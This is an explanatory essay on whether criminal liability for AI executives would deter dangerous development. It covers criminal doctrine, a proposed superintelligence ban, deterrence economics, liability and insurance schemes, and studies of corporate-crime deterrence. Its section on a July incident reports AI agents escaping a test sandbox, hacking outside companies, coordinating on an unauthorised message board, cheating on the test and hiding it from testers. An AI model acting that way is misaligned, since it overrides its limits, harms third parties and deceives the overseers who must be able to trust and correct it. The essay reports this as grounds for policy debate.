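# Would personal criminal liability make AI developers safer or mainly chill development?

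## What is being proposed, and what is in dispute?

Personal criminal liability means that an individual, as opposed to a company, can be convicted and punished, including with prison. Existing rules on artificial intelligence (AI) mostly apply to companies, and the penalties are mostly fines. In 2026 some American lawmakers and commentators called for prison for executives whose companies build or release dangerous AI systems, and perhaps for the researchers who build them. They expect the threat of prison to make developers careful, while critics expect it to make developers secretive or drive them abroad or out of useful work.

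### Guilty acts and guilty minds

A conviction generally requires proof of a wrongful act or omission and of a culpable state of mind, or mens rea, according to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers to crimes involving generative AI. Some states of mind are more culpable than others. Suppose an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) breaks into a hospital's network during a test. A chief executive who ordered the break-in acted with intent. One who learned that it was under way and let it continue acted with knowledge. Prosecutors can also establish knowledge by showing wilful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of incriminating facts. An executive who went ahead with the test after engineers warned that the agent could escape the test environment was reckless, because the executive consciously took a serious and unjustified risk. One who never thought to ask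 whether the environment was sealed may be guilty of criminal negligence, which is a gross failure to notice a serious risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. An executive who took every sensible precaution could be guilty only of a strict liability offence, which requires no proof of a guilty state of mind.

A company has no mind of its own, so courts attribute to it the state of mind of people who work for it. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, describes two ways courts do this. American courts hold a company responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit. English courts hold it responsible for what a senior manager does within that manager's authority. A judge can then fine the company or put it on probation, but cannot jail it.

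A company's conviction does not make its executives guilty. To imprison one of them, a prosecutor normally has to prove that person's own act and state of mind. The Supreme Court allowed an exception in two food and drug cases, *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975), upholding the convictions of senior officers for what their employees had done, whether or not the officers knew of it. An officer who was powerless to prevent the violation has a defence. But the Court has largely kept strict liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties, so these cases are a poor model for a long prison term. Legislatures that want long terms usually require proof of greater fault. Slabe, a policy adviser in Australia, led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences under which a death caused by negligence can cost the employer tens of millions and send an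 officer to prison for up to 25 years.

Existing criminal law fits poorly when an AI system acts on its own. The system is not a legal person, so prosecutors cannot charge it. It is not an employee or a senior manager either, so existing doctrine does not treat its acts as the company's. The people who built it may not have wanted or foreseen what it did. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who knowingly or intentionally access computers without authorization, and an engineer whose AI system escapes during testing has usually not done that.

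In the forum exchange *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, one participant compared the developer to a dog owner, who should pay for the victim's stitches but whom it would be "frankly deranged" to treat as having bitten someone on purpose. That is right, but a dog owner can still face a murder charge based on what she herself knew and did. Marjorie Knoller of California kept two large dogs with a record of about 30 alarming incidents. She ignored repeated warnings, admitted that she was not strong enough to control the dogs, and walked them unmuzzled through her apartment building, where they killed a neighbour. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder. The trial judge ordered a new trial on that charge, and the appeals centred on how much she had to know to be guilty. The state's Supreme Court held that she had to be aware she was endangering another person's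 life.

Prosecutors have had less success with this approach against the makers of machines. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a Pinto's fuel tank fire killed three people, arguing that Ford's executives knew of the design flaw and preferred to save money. The jury acquitted the company. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber or its engineers and instead charged the distracted backup driver.

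If a user commits a crime with the developer's product, the developer is at most a helper, and a prosecutor generally has to show that the helper meant the crime to succeed. Just Security compares two cases. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising site, rewrote prostitution advertisements and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderation. Two company officers pleaded guilty, and juries convicted three more. FedEx kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies despite official warnings, but gave them the same service as other customers, and the government dropped its case four days into the trial. Most AI developers' conduct seems closer to FedEx's than to Backpage's.

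### The July escape

These doctrines do not cover the event that set off the 2026 debate. In July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents internally with reduced safeguards. By Slabe's account, the agents escaped their sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), reached the open internet, and hacked at least two companies to cheat on the test and cover their tracks. One was Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that around 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and around 700 had taken part in the attack. According to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Its rival Anthropic then reviewed its own test runs and disclosed three intrusions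 it had missed, and Meta made a similar disclosure.

Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage rather than sue, which Slabe considers rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. He objects that no offence squarely fits what happened, although a human who had done what the agents did would have committed a series of crimes. Even if OpenAI's managers were reckless or negligent in running the test as they did, that would not have led to a conviction, because a person cannot commit the crime of hacking by carelessness alone. Slabe would fill the gap with an offence of failing to prevent harm that applies only to companies.

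### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, went much further in a bill they announced on 3 September 2026. They cited the July escape and old promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. They think the companies have done nothing meaningful to act on those promises.

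In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary for the public, Sanders and Casar propose banning any person or entity from developing or deploying superintelligence. A system qualifies as superintelligence if it shows, or could easily be modified to show, capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The bill would pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written rules. Anyone who attempts to violate or circumvent the ban or the pause would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors liken to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty". The blogger Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence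 Act*, takes this to mean dissolution by court order, and contrasts it with the European Union's AI Act, which caps penalties at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September and published its full text, which seems to define superintelligence more narrowly than the earlier "match or exceed" wording. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that a system must now exceed human performance in most domains or tasks. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that, on the day the sponsors announced the proposal, OpenAI released Astra, a model its president thought might count as artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that equals human reasoning. The new definition is a large change for potential defendants, because under the earlier wording a prosecutor could have argued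 that a banned system was already on sale.

The scope of the ban is less clear than that of the pause, which covers systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. Casar also spoke of banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes the last of these only as a warning sign for the new department to watch. Which account is right could determine whether someone goes to prison. OpenAI's agents tried in July to hide their cheating from the people testing them, so if a capacity to deceive is enough for the ban, the bill would have made building them a crime. The sponsors' summary also leaves open what mental state a prosecutor must prove.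 The word "attempts" suggests intent, since attempt crimes ordinarily require it, but a researcher may intend to train a model without knowing that it will fall under the ban.

The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that shares many of the sponsors' fears, asked for "a more measured approach". Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reported that at the start of December Sanders was still urging the Senate to pass a pause and a ban. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

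### Drunk drivers

The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *On the Money*, thinks prosecutors can begin without any of this. He argues that AI companies are failing to control a product they know is dangerous, and that laws already exist for the damage. He does not trust the Trump administration to regulate AI or to prosecute anyone over it in the public interest, so he looks to state prosecutors; Florida is already investigating OpenAI. He sets extinction aside and gives the examples of an AI system that hacks a city's traffic controls and causes fatal crashes, one that falsifies clinical trial data so that regulators approve a bad drug, and one that scrambles a bank's records beyond repair. He considers each very unlikely, but thinks so many disasters of this size are possible that a serious one is probably not far off. He argues that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI would take precautions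 now if they believed they might spend years in prison for such a disaster. Society jails drunk drivers because they knowingly multiply the chance of an accident, and Baker would hold AI executives to the same standard.

Baker is partly right about existing law. His traffic case is the easiest, because homicide law already covers recklessness and often criminal negligence. The bank case is harder, and a break-in like July's, with no one hurt, is harder still. The drunk-driving analogy also goes beyond present law. Driving drunk is a crime whether or not anyone gets hurt, and legislatures have set a blood-alcohol limit for drivers. Baker's earlier version of the column, *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences* (2026), applies the standard to "testing without appropriate safeguards". No general criminal statute forbids that, and nobody has settled what the equivalent of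 the blood-alcohol limit would be.

Opponents reply that executives who fear prison will commission fewer tests that could produce damaging results, keep less detailed records and move work out of prosecutors' reach. The public would then learn less about AI systems, they argue, and the systems would be no safer. They add that the fear will most affect cautious firms and volunteers who publish software without a lawyer to consult.

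### What each side would have to show

Criminal liability is meant to discourage some activity. If fear of prison leads a company to cancel a test because nobody has checked the sandbox, deterrence has worked. But if a company shelves a well-tested medical model because its lawyers cannot tell what conduct would be criminal, the public loses the model and gains no safety. This second effect is called over-deterrence, or a chilling effect when described from the perspective of those who hold back. A count of abandoned projects is weak evidence of either effect unless we know which projects were abandoned.

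People who disagree about how much society would lose by deterring developers often use different comparisons. Sanders and Casar use nuclear weapons, which no private firm should build, so nothing is lost if every builder is deterred. Slabe observes that society would also lose little by deterring some transport of nuclear waste, because that activity serves one narrow purpose, whereas the beneficial uses of AI are not limited in this way. Both can be right if the ban is precise enough to cover only superintelligence, but a vague ban will also deter people doing ordinary work in related areas.

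The quarrel contains at least five factual claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

- Leaders would take more care. This requires executives to think prosecution likely enough to matter, and to know what would keep them out of prison. Slabe concedes that even the company offences he favours rarely produce convictions; he expects them to work by changing industry practice.
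- Developers would hide or avoid knowledge. Guilt on the upper rungs depends on what a person was aware of, so an executive can lower the risk of conviction by leaving a test undone or a result unwritten. A negligence offence weakens that incentive, since failing to look can itself be the fault.
- Staff would go quiet. An engineer who reports a leaking sandbox may be supplying evidence against a colleague, or against himself. Anthropic found its three intrusions by searching its own records and then disclosed them, and this is the kind of candour at risk.
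- People and firms would leave. A dangerous project that closes is a gain for safety, but one that reopens in another country is not, and the prospect of China continuing alone has been a central argument against sweeping restrictions. Against this, Cappelletti reports that employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, among them a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. They are volunteers for the cause and may not resemble their colleagues.
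- Publishers of code would stop. The worry is sharpest for open weights, a trained model's parameters published so that anyone can download, run and change the model. The publisher cannot recall them or watch what strangers do with them, so a crime that depended on later harm would leave that person's freedom in the strangers' hands.

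## Why threaten prison when companies can be fined or sued?

Fines and lawsuits already give a company some reason to be careful. Economists have worked out when that reason is too weak and when threatening people inside the company can make up the difference. Their analysis gives advocates of prison a good argument against relying on fines, but it also shows a weakness in using prison as the remedy.

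### The expected penalty

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats an offender as someone taking a gamble. A person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from the best other use of the same time and resources. Deterrence depends on the expected penalty, which is the probability of conviction multiplied by the size of the punishment. A 10% chance of a $1 million fine and a 1% chance of a $10 million fine both carry an expected penalty of $100,000, so they would equally deter someone indifferent to risk. People with experience of the courts tend to think that certainty of conviction matters more than severity, which in Becker's model implies that offenders prefer risk.

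Prison fits the same formula once we put a money value on it. Becker adds the prisoner's lost earnings to the value the prisoner places on lost freedom and consumption. By this measure, a year in prison costs a chief executive far more than it costs a burglar. The executive also has more reason to spend heavily on lawyers, which lowers the probability of conviction.

Becker preferred fines wherever they work. A fine moves money from the offender to everyone else, so society loses almost nothing except the expense of collecting it. Prison hurts the prisoner and also costs the public money for guards and buildings. He saw no point in jail when companies break antitrust law. He would fine them the amount of the harm, and more if some offenders escape. If courts convict one offender in four, the fine should be four times the harm. He made an exception for harm that exceeds the offender's resources,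 because the offender can't pay a large enough fine. The law then has to add prison or some other punishment.

### When the harm is larger than the company

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed what happens when people cannot pay for all the harm they might do. Someone with $30,000 has the same reason to avoid a $100,000 accident as a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage and spend too little on running it safely.

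Suppose someone spends *x* on care, leaving a probability *p(x)* of an accident that would cause a loss *L*. Society does best with the level of care that minimises *x + p(x)L*. A person who is indifferent to risk, has assets *y*, and must pay whenever an accident happens minimises *x + p(x)y* instead. If *y* is smaller than *L*, an extra dollar of care saves that person less than it saves society, so the person takes too little care.

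In an example with invented figures, an AI company worth $500 billion is about to launch a model. Delaying the launch for more safety work would cost the company $2 billion and cut the chance of a $5 trillion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. (For comparison, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that Covid cost the United States $16 trillion.) Society would gain 0.1% of $5 trillion from the delay, or $5 billion in expectation, which is well above the $2 billion cost. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so the delay would reduce its expected liability by only 0.1% of $500 billion, or $0.5 billion. Because that is less than the delay would cost, the company launches without the extra safety work.

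Raising the fine to $50 trillion would change nothing. Delaying would make financial sense only if the company were worth at least $2 trillion. The "corporate death penalty" in the Sanders–Casar bill would dissolve the company, but after a disaster this would only take from shareholders what they had already lost. It could still deter violations that had not yet hurt anyone.

Shavell found the problem less severe under a negligence rule, because a company that takes proper care then owes nothing. If a court would treat the delay as proper care, the company would avoid the whole 0.2% chance of losing $500 billion. The saving would double to $1 billion, which is still half of what the delay costs.

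This company could pay in full for a smaller disaster, such as one as damaging as Hurricane Katrina, which Friedman says did $125 billion in damage. Its interest in preventing a disaster of that size would therefore match society's. But Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes so large that nobody could compensate the victims.

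Harsher penalties on the company can also backfire, which is a reason to consider penalties for individuals. The legal scholars Hamdani and Klement, using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as their example, argue that penalties harsh enough to destroy a professional firm may discourage it from monitoring its own people.

### Why punish an employee as well?

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, find that punishing employees can be useful even when their company pays for all the harm it causes. The company wants them to be careful, but it can only fire or sue them. A fired employee can find another job, and an employee who loses a lawsuit can pay only so much. The state can take more, partly because people who face jail for not paying a fine will borrow from relatives to pay it.

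In their numerical example, an accident costs $500,000 and has a 4% chance of happening if an employee is careless and a 1% chance if the employee is careful. Being careful therefore prevents $15,000 of expected harm, and it costs the employee the equivalent of $2,000. The company's harshest sanction is to withhold the employee's pay of about $32,000 if there is an accident. Carelessness adds a 3% chance of losing that pay, an expected loss of less than $1,000, so the employee does not bother to be careful. If the state adds a $100,000 fine that the company could not have collected, the expected loss from carelessness rises to about $4,000, and the employee takes care.

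The company is better off too. It pays higher wages to employees who risk a fine, but it pays for fewer accidents, and its cost per unit of output falls from $50,000 to $38,000. That cost falls by another $1,000 if the court subtracts the employee's fine from what the company owes, as Polinsky and Shavell recommend.

Polinsky and Shavell turn to prison when even a fine that takes everything an employee has is too small to deter. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) likewise treat it as a second-best option, for cases in which an employee's assets or a statutory cap keep fines too low. Polinsky and Shavell would punish employees only for negligence, but hold the company liable whether or not anyone was careless. Employees who can avoid punishment by meeting a standard have a strong reason to meet it, so the threat of prison can work without the state having to imprison many people.

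In some AI cases, the threat of being fired may be too weak to deter carelessness. Suppose an engineer skips a check that the employer wanted done on a test environment. The employer can fire the engineer, but that is a weak threat if a rival would make an offer the following week. When a large team built the system, it is also hard to identify who was responsible, and Polinsky and Shavell point out that employees have even less incentive to be careful if the company may never find out.

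Polinsky and Shavell assume that the company pays for the full harm and wants its staff to take care. Those assumptions don't fit the decision to launch in the invented example, where the company pays for a tenth of the harm and wants to launch. Prison can help there only if the threat of it makes the executive act against the company's financial interest.

### What the executive stands to lose

An executive in the same example, again with invented figures, gains $10 million personally from the early launch, values avoiding prison at $200 million, and has a 30% chance of conviction if the disaster happens. Launching early raises the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The extra expected penalty is 0.1% × 30% × $200 million, or $60,000, which is far less than the $10 million gain, so the executive still launches early.

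Only very large changes would reverse this. If conviction were certain, the extra penalty would be $200,000. If the legislature doubled the sentence and the executive minded it twice as much, the extra penalty would be $120,000. The executive's fear of prison would have to be more than 160 times what the formula allows, and only evidence about how real executives behave can show whether it is. The company also expects a net gain of $1.5 billion from launching early, and it could pay a small part of that to a chief executive who was worried about prison.

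Fines fail to deter the largest harms because the company cannot pay them, and prison may fail to deter them because the disaster is so unlikely. This second problem applies to any punishment that comes only after a disaster, but not to punishment for the dangerous launch itself.

The threat of prison after a disaster would do more where harm is fairly likely and the company is poor. Suppose a start-up worth $20 million carelessly releases a product that adds a 20% chance of $1 billion in damage. The company's expected loss is only $4 million, while society's is $200 million. If the founder fears prison as much as the executive in the earlier example and has the same 30% chance of conviction, the founder faces an extra expected penalty of $12 million, enough to outweigh a $10 million gain. Dean Baker's proposal to prosecute the heads of the big AI companies falls between these cases, since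 the disasters he has in mind are smaller than $5 trillion and he expects one before long. But the threat of prison would deter the executive in the example only if an early launch raised the chance of disaster by about 17 percentage points or more.

### Disasters that leave nobody to punish

The calculations so far assume that the courts survive. Weil observes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that nobody can sue over human extinction, and that a smaller catastrophe could still leave the legal system unable to function. Prosecutors would face the same problem, and the executive might also be dead. Someone who launches a system knowing that it could kill them has already accepted a worse risk than prison, so a sentence they would serve only if they survived adds very little deterrence.

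Many executives will not believe in the danger. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, warn of something like a winner's curse, in which the companies most eager to release models are those that judge their own models the safest, however irrationally. Their point is about lawsuits, but it applies equally to prison, because an executive who puts the chance of disaster at zero will give the $200 million no weight.

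Unlike fines, prison also requires the state to run prisons and deprives society of the prisoner's work. Polinsky and Shavell add that if we count the prisoner's own suffering, the best sentence may be no prison at all. But locking up a few executives would be a trivial loss beside a $5 trillion disaster, and a threat that works seldom has to be carried out. Mistaken punishment is likely to do more harm. Polinsky and Shavell note that if courts sometimes punish people who met the standard, employees will take excessive care or avoid worthwhile projects. AI developers have no settled standard to meet, so they have more reason than most to fear being punished by mistake.

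### Suing for near misses

The main civil proposals are meant to make the company bear the whole risk without jailing anyone. The simplest is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would apply it to developers of the most powerful models. The bill covers disasters that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, cause $1 billion or more in property damage or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. Victims would not have to prove negligence, which is very difficult when the evidence is inside the developer's lab, and the developer could not argue in its defence that the model had acted on its own. These rules would help victims, but strict liability does not increase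 the amount a company is able to pay. The $500 billion company in the first version of the example launched even though it was strictly liable.

Law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), would combine strict liability with punitive damages for near misses, so that a company pays for the disaster it risked while it still has money. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each victim would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation for the harm.

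This works only if there are enough near misses. According to Weil, with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum, but with only ten, they probably cannot deal with the most extreme risks. In the example, the disaster causes $5 trillion in harm, ten times what the company is worth. Ten near misses per disaster would barely suffice, because each award would have to equal the company's entire value. With 1,000, each award would be about $5 billion, which the company could pay.

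Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. Courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award them, and they dislike awards that are a large multiple of the actual harm. In the clinical trial case, the multiple is 200. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules. He accepts that the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen is hard to estimate, but he points out that a regulator has to make the same estimate earlier and with less information. In the forum discussion *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he agreed that companies might learn to eliminate the near misses while leaving most of the catastrophic risk in place. He would therefore tie the damages to how closely the risk of near misses correlates with the risk of catastrophe.

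Weil's scheme also works only if someone sues. The July escape looks like the kind of near miss he has in mind, but Hugging Face did not sue. Criminal law has an advantage here because a prosecutor would not have needed Hugging Face's consent. However, a legislature could also let public officials bring civil claims, as the Future of Life Institute's bill does for harms above its threshold.

Van der Merwe and colleagues worry more generally that strict liability may lead AI companies to abandon projects that would benefit society overall, because the companies would pay for all of the harm but capture only part of the benefit. Weil replies that governments should subsidise the benefits directly, since letting companies impose risks on strangers is a badly targeted subsidy. He is right in principle, but a legislature could easily impose the liability and never enact the subsidy. Ball (2025),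 in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would instead shield developers who join a private oversight scheme from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. His shield would not cover harm from a developer's own use of a model, so it would probably not have protected OpenAI in July.

### Insurers and rival companies

Compulsory insurance would lead the company in the invented example to wait, if someone could sell the policy. A fair premium for full cover would be $10 billion if the company launched early and $5 billion if it waited, so waiting would save $5 billion in premiums and cost $2 billion. The company would not buy such a policy voluntarily, because most of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

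If the insurer cannot tell a careful company from a careless one, it charges both the same premium, and a company gains nothing by waiting. Insurance can even make companies less careful. Shavell gives the case of a utility that might pay for extra inspections to protect $200 million of its own assets. Once the law makes it buy a $1 billion policy, it may stop paying for any inspections that the insurer does not notice. A legislature could instead require companies to hold a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this can keep out poorer firms whose activities are worthwhile.

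It is also unclear whether anyone could insure a catastrophe on this scale. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers usually insist on a cap, and that the risks here are deeply uncertain and unprecedented. For nuclear power, the United States required insurance and limited operators' liability. Weil rejects that approach for AI because it leaves the public with the largest losses, which are the ones he most wants developers to worry about. He would require more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not persuade an insurer or its own investors to cover the potential losses from a model could not deploy it, so the decision would no longer rest only with the people most confident that the model is safe.

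Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risk, concedes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win business and helped clients hide information. He recommends a narrow requirement that covers only catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer that the major developers own jointly. This insurer would know the industry well and would have no competitors to undercut. But if most of its money came from the same few developers, it could not pay out much more than they could together.

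Friedman would have the rest of the industry pay whatever the responsible company cannot, with riskier companies paying larger shares. In the example, the others would owe $4.5 trillion. The launching company still has only $500 billion to lose, so its own calculation does not change. But the delay would save its rivals $4.5 billion in expectation, so they would have good reason to press for it, and could even pay the $2 billion themselves and still gain. Friedman expects companies to agree on safety practices and audits, and would add an antitrust exemption to make clear that they may. One objection is that companies will take more risks if others pay for the damage. Friedman thinks the cleanest answer is probably to make the others pay only once the responsible company has nothing left, so that it has as much to lose as it does now. But he doubts that this is always wise for AI, since it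 could ruin a company on the verge of a safety breakthrough, so he also considers letting the others pay sooner, perhaps as a loan that the responsible company has to repay. The scheme requires the rivals to have $4.5 trillion and to learn of a dangerous launch before it happens.

### Taking back the executive's pay

A clawback, which makes an executive return pay after something goes wrong, targets the same person as a prison sentence but needs no criminal trial. A clawback used only after a disaster is an even weaker deterrent than prison. Reclaiming the $10 million would cost the executive in the example an expected $20,000. Polinsky and Shavell's example of a careless employee shows the same limit, because the company already withholds all of the employee's pay after an accident and that is not enough.

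Making executives forfeit pay could deter them much more if near misses triggered the forfeiture and if it covered more than the bonus. Suppose that near misses are a hundred times as common as disasters, that launching early raises the chance of a near miss from 10% to 20%, and that the executive would forfeit $150 million in deferred shares. Launching early would then cost the executive an expected $15 million, which is more than the $10 million gain and 250 times the expected penalty from prison. The law would have to require such a term, because the company also profits from the launch and would have little reason to write the term into the contract or enforce it.

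## Does the risk of prison change what executives do?

In the invented example, the executive would cancel the early launch only if they feared prison more than 160 times as much as the economists' formula assumes. This is possible, because people may fear prison far more than its likelihood justifies. Criminologists have studied for decades what deters corporate crime, mostly pollution and financial offences, and competition authorities have asked companies which penalties worry them. The evidence is poor, but on the whole it suggests that the threat of a long sentence does little to deter executives unless they expect to be caught.

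### What the pooled studies found

Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) produced the first systematic review of the field, *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews of evidence on social policy. They looked for studies that measured corporate offending under different degrees of legal pressure. They judged 265 studies eligible, but many did not report the figures needed to calculate an effect, and the published summary covers 106.

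They sorted the studies by type of intervention and by whether the offender was an individual or a company. "Punitive sanctions" included fines, prosecutions, convictions and jail, whether for the company or for a manager. "Regulatory policy" meant measures that make discovery more likely, such as extra inspections or a bigger budget for the agency. The table gives average correlations between stronger intervention and less offending, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. All the correlations come from studies that compared people or companies at a single point in time.

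| Intervention | Offending by individuals | Offending by companies |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions | 0.03 (11 studies), not significant | 0.08 (10 studies), not significant |
| Regulatory policy | 0.10 (2 studies), significant | −0.06 (18 studies), not significant |
| Several interventions together | 0.10 (5 studies), significant | 0.11 (6 studies), significant |

The estimate most relevant to jailing executives is 0.03, for the effect of punishment on individuals. Its margin of error runs from −0.08 to 0.14, so punishment may have no effect, a modest deterrent effect, or even a slightly harmful one. Studies that followed offending over time would be more convincing, but the reviewers could use only two for individuals, and the margin of error was enormous. They had too little data to estimate how new laws affect individuals. For companies, five studies of new laws showed a tiny reduction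 in offending that narrowly missed statistical significance.

Simpson and colleagues concluded that the evidence "fails to show a consistent deterrent effect of punitive sanctions". This doesn't establish that prison fails to deter, because "punitive sanctions" includes both jail and fines, and a weak average could hide a strong effect of jail. The offences are also remote from AI. Environmental crimes account for nearly half of the measured effects and financial crimes for another 30%, while consumer safety, probably the closest match to releasing a dangerous model, accounts for 0.6%.

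Where the reviewers could compare study designs, the more careful studies tended to find less deterrence. Experiments found less deterrence than other designs, and studies that controlled for other influences found less than those that did not. For example, a prosecution usually brings bad publicity, and a study that cannot separate the two may include the publicity's effect in its estimate of the prosecution's effect.

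CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime policies, used the review to label corporate crime deterrence "Ineffective". That label is too strong. The rating covers only offending by companies, and its conclusion about regulation is based on the 18 studies in the table. Simpson and colleagues also had eight studies that compared groups of companies, and these found a large and significant reduction in offending where regulation was stronger. Nobody has explained why the two sets of studies contradict each other.

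A second analysis by much the same team, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), used 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Regulatory policy was the only single intervention that significantly reduced offending by companies, though this result varied with the type of study. Combinations of interventions reduced offending by both companies and individuals. The researchers recommended consistent inspections with some cooperation or education, backed by a mix of other measures.

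Prison could be part of such a mixture, but the analysis cannot show whether it would contribute anything. Many of the "combinations" in the 2014 review were indexes that the original researchers had built, for example by adding together a manager's answers about the chances of prosecution and inspection. A broad index may predict offending better because it measures legal pressure more accurately, not because governments get better results by using several penalties at once.

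The criminologist John Braithwaite, an advocate of mixing persuasion with punishment, found the 2016 conclusions credible given the limited data. He argued in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite, 2016) that researchers should focus less on the number of offences and more on the harm the law exists to prevent. Governments care about workplace safety violations mainly because workers get hurt. The same applies to AI, because a new offence might lead every company to file its paperwork on time without making any model safer.

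In *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence*, Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson (2020) planned to update the 2016 analysis with studies from 2012 to 2018, and hoped to report by August 2021. The update does not seem to have appeared. An online map of research on the rule of law lists it as "Ongoing", and two members of the team still cited the 2016 analysis in *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026). That paper reviews 33 studies that followed companies over time. It notes that companies rarely face criminal sanctions, and that nobody knows how civil, administrative and criminal action together affect their conduct.

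### Asking managers

Because prosecutions are rare, some researchers describe an illegal act to managers and ask how likely they would be to do the same. *Why Managers Fail to Do the Right Thing* (Smith, Simpson and Huang, 2007) used this method to test a model of corporate offending on a sample of American managers. The threat of legal action had no direct effect on their willingness to offend. Their willingness depended partly on whether they thought the act was wrong, on obedience to authority, and on what they expected to happen if people linked them to the act but they faced no formal punishment.

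The threat of punishment did seem to work indirectly, by affecting how wrong managers thought the act was and what consequences they expected. If so, a new AI offence might do some good even with few prosecutions, provided people in the industry came to see the conduct as shameful. The finding on obedience supports aiming the offence at whoever gives the orders.

Competition law offers a more direct comparison of prison with fines, because Britain can jail people for taking part in cartels, in which competitors secretly agree to fix prices or share out customers. The UK government's *The deterrent effect of competition authorities’ work* (2017) summarises a 2007 survey by Deloitte for the Office of Fair Trading, then the country's competition regulator. Lawyers and companies ranked criminal penalties as the strongest deterrent, followed by disqualification from serving as a company director.

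A larger survey for the same regulator by London Economics (2011) covered more than 500 large and 300 smaller companies. Businesses named reputational damage and criminal sanctions as the most important reasons to comply, with fines close behind. The specialist lawyers who advise them put fines first and criminal sanctions second.

Survey results from other countries are mixed. According to the UK government review, a 2005 survey of Australian business people did not support the idea that they saw prison as much worse than the penalties they already faced. Dutch researchers asked companies and their advisers to choose repeatedly between hypothetical situations. A personal fine raised the probability of compliance by 13 percentage points, and a large fine on the company had about half that effect. This is some of the better evidence that personal penalties affect compliance, but it concerns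 fines rather than prison.

None of these results comes close to showing that executives fear prison 160 times as much as they should. The same review cites two American antitrust scholars, Lande and Davis, who valued a year in prison at $2 million, based partly on what courts award for wrongful imprisonment. At that rate, a 20-year sentence would equal a loss of $40 million, a fifth of what the executive in the hypothetical example would pay to avoid prison. A very rich person would presumably pay more than Lande and Davis assumed, but the example already allows for that.

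Stated fear should carry less weight than changed behaviour as evidence of deterrence, because few directors will tell a regulator's researchers that the law does not worry them. When Deloitte carried out its survey, no British court had yet convicted anyone of the cartel offence, so people were ranking a penalty they had never seen imposed. Researchers who use hypothetical cases also tell managers that the act is illegal and invite them to think about it, whereas an executive deciding whether to launch a model may never think of the decision as a possible crime. Simpson and colleagues found that studies based on self-reports usually showed more deterrence than studies based on official records.

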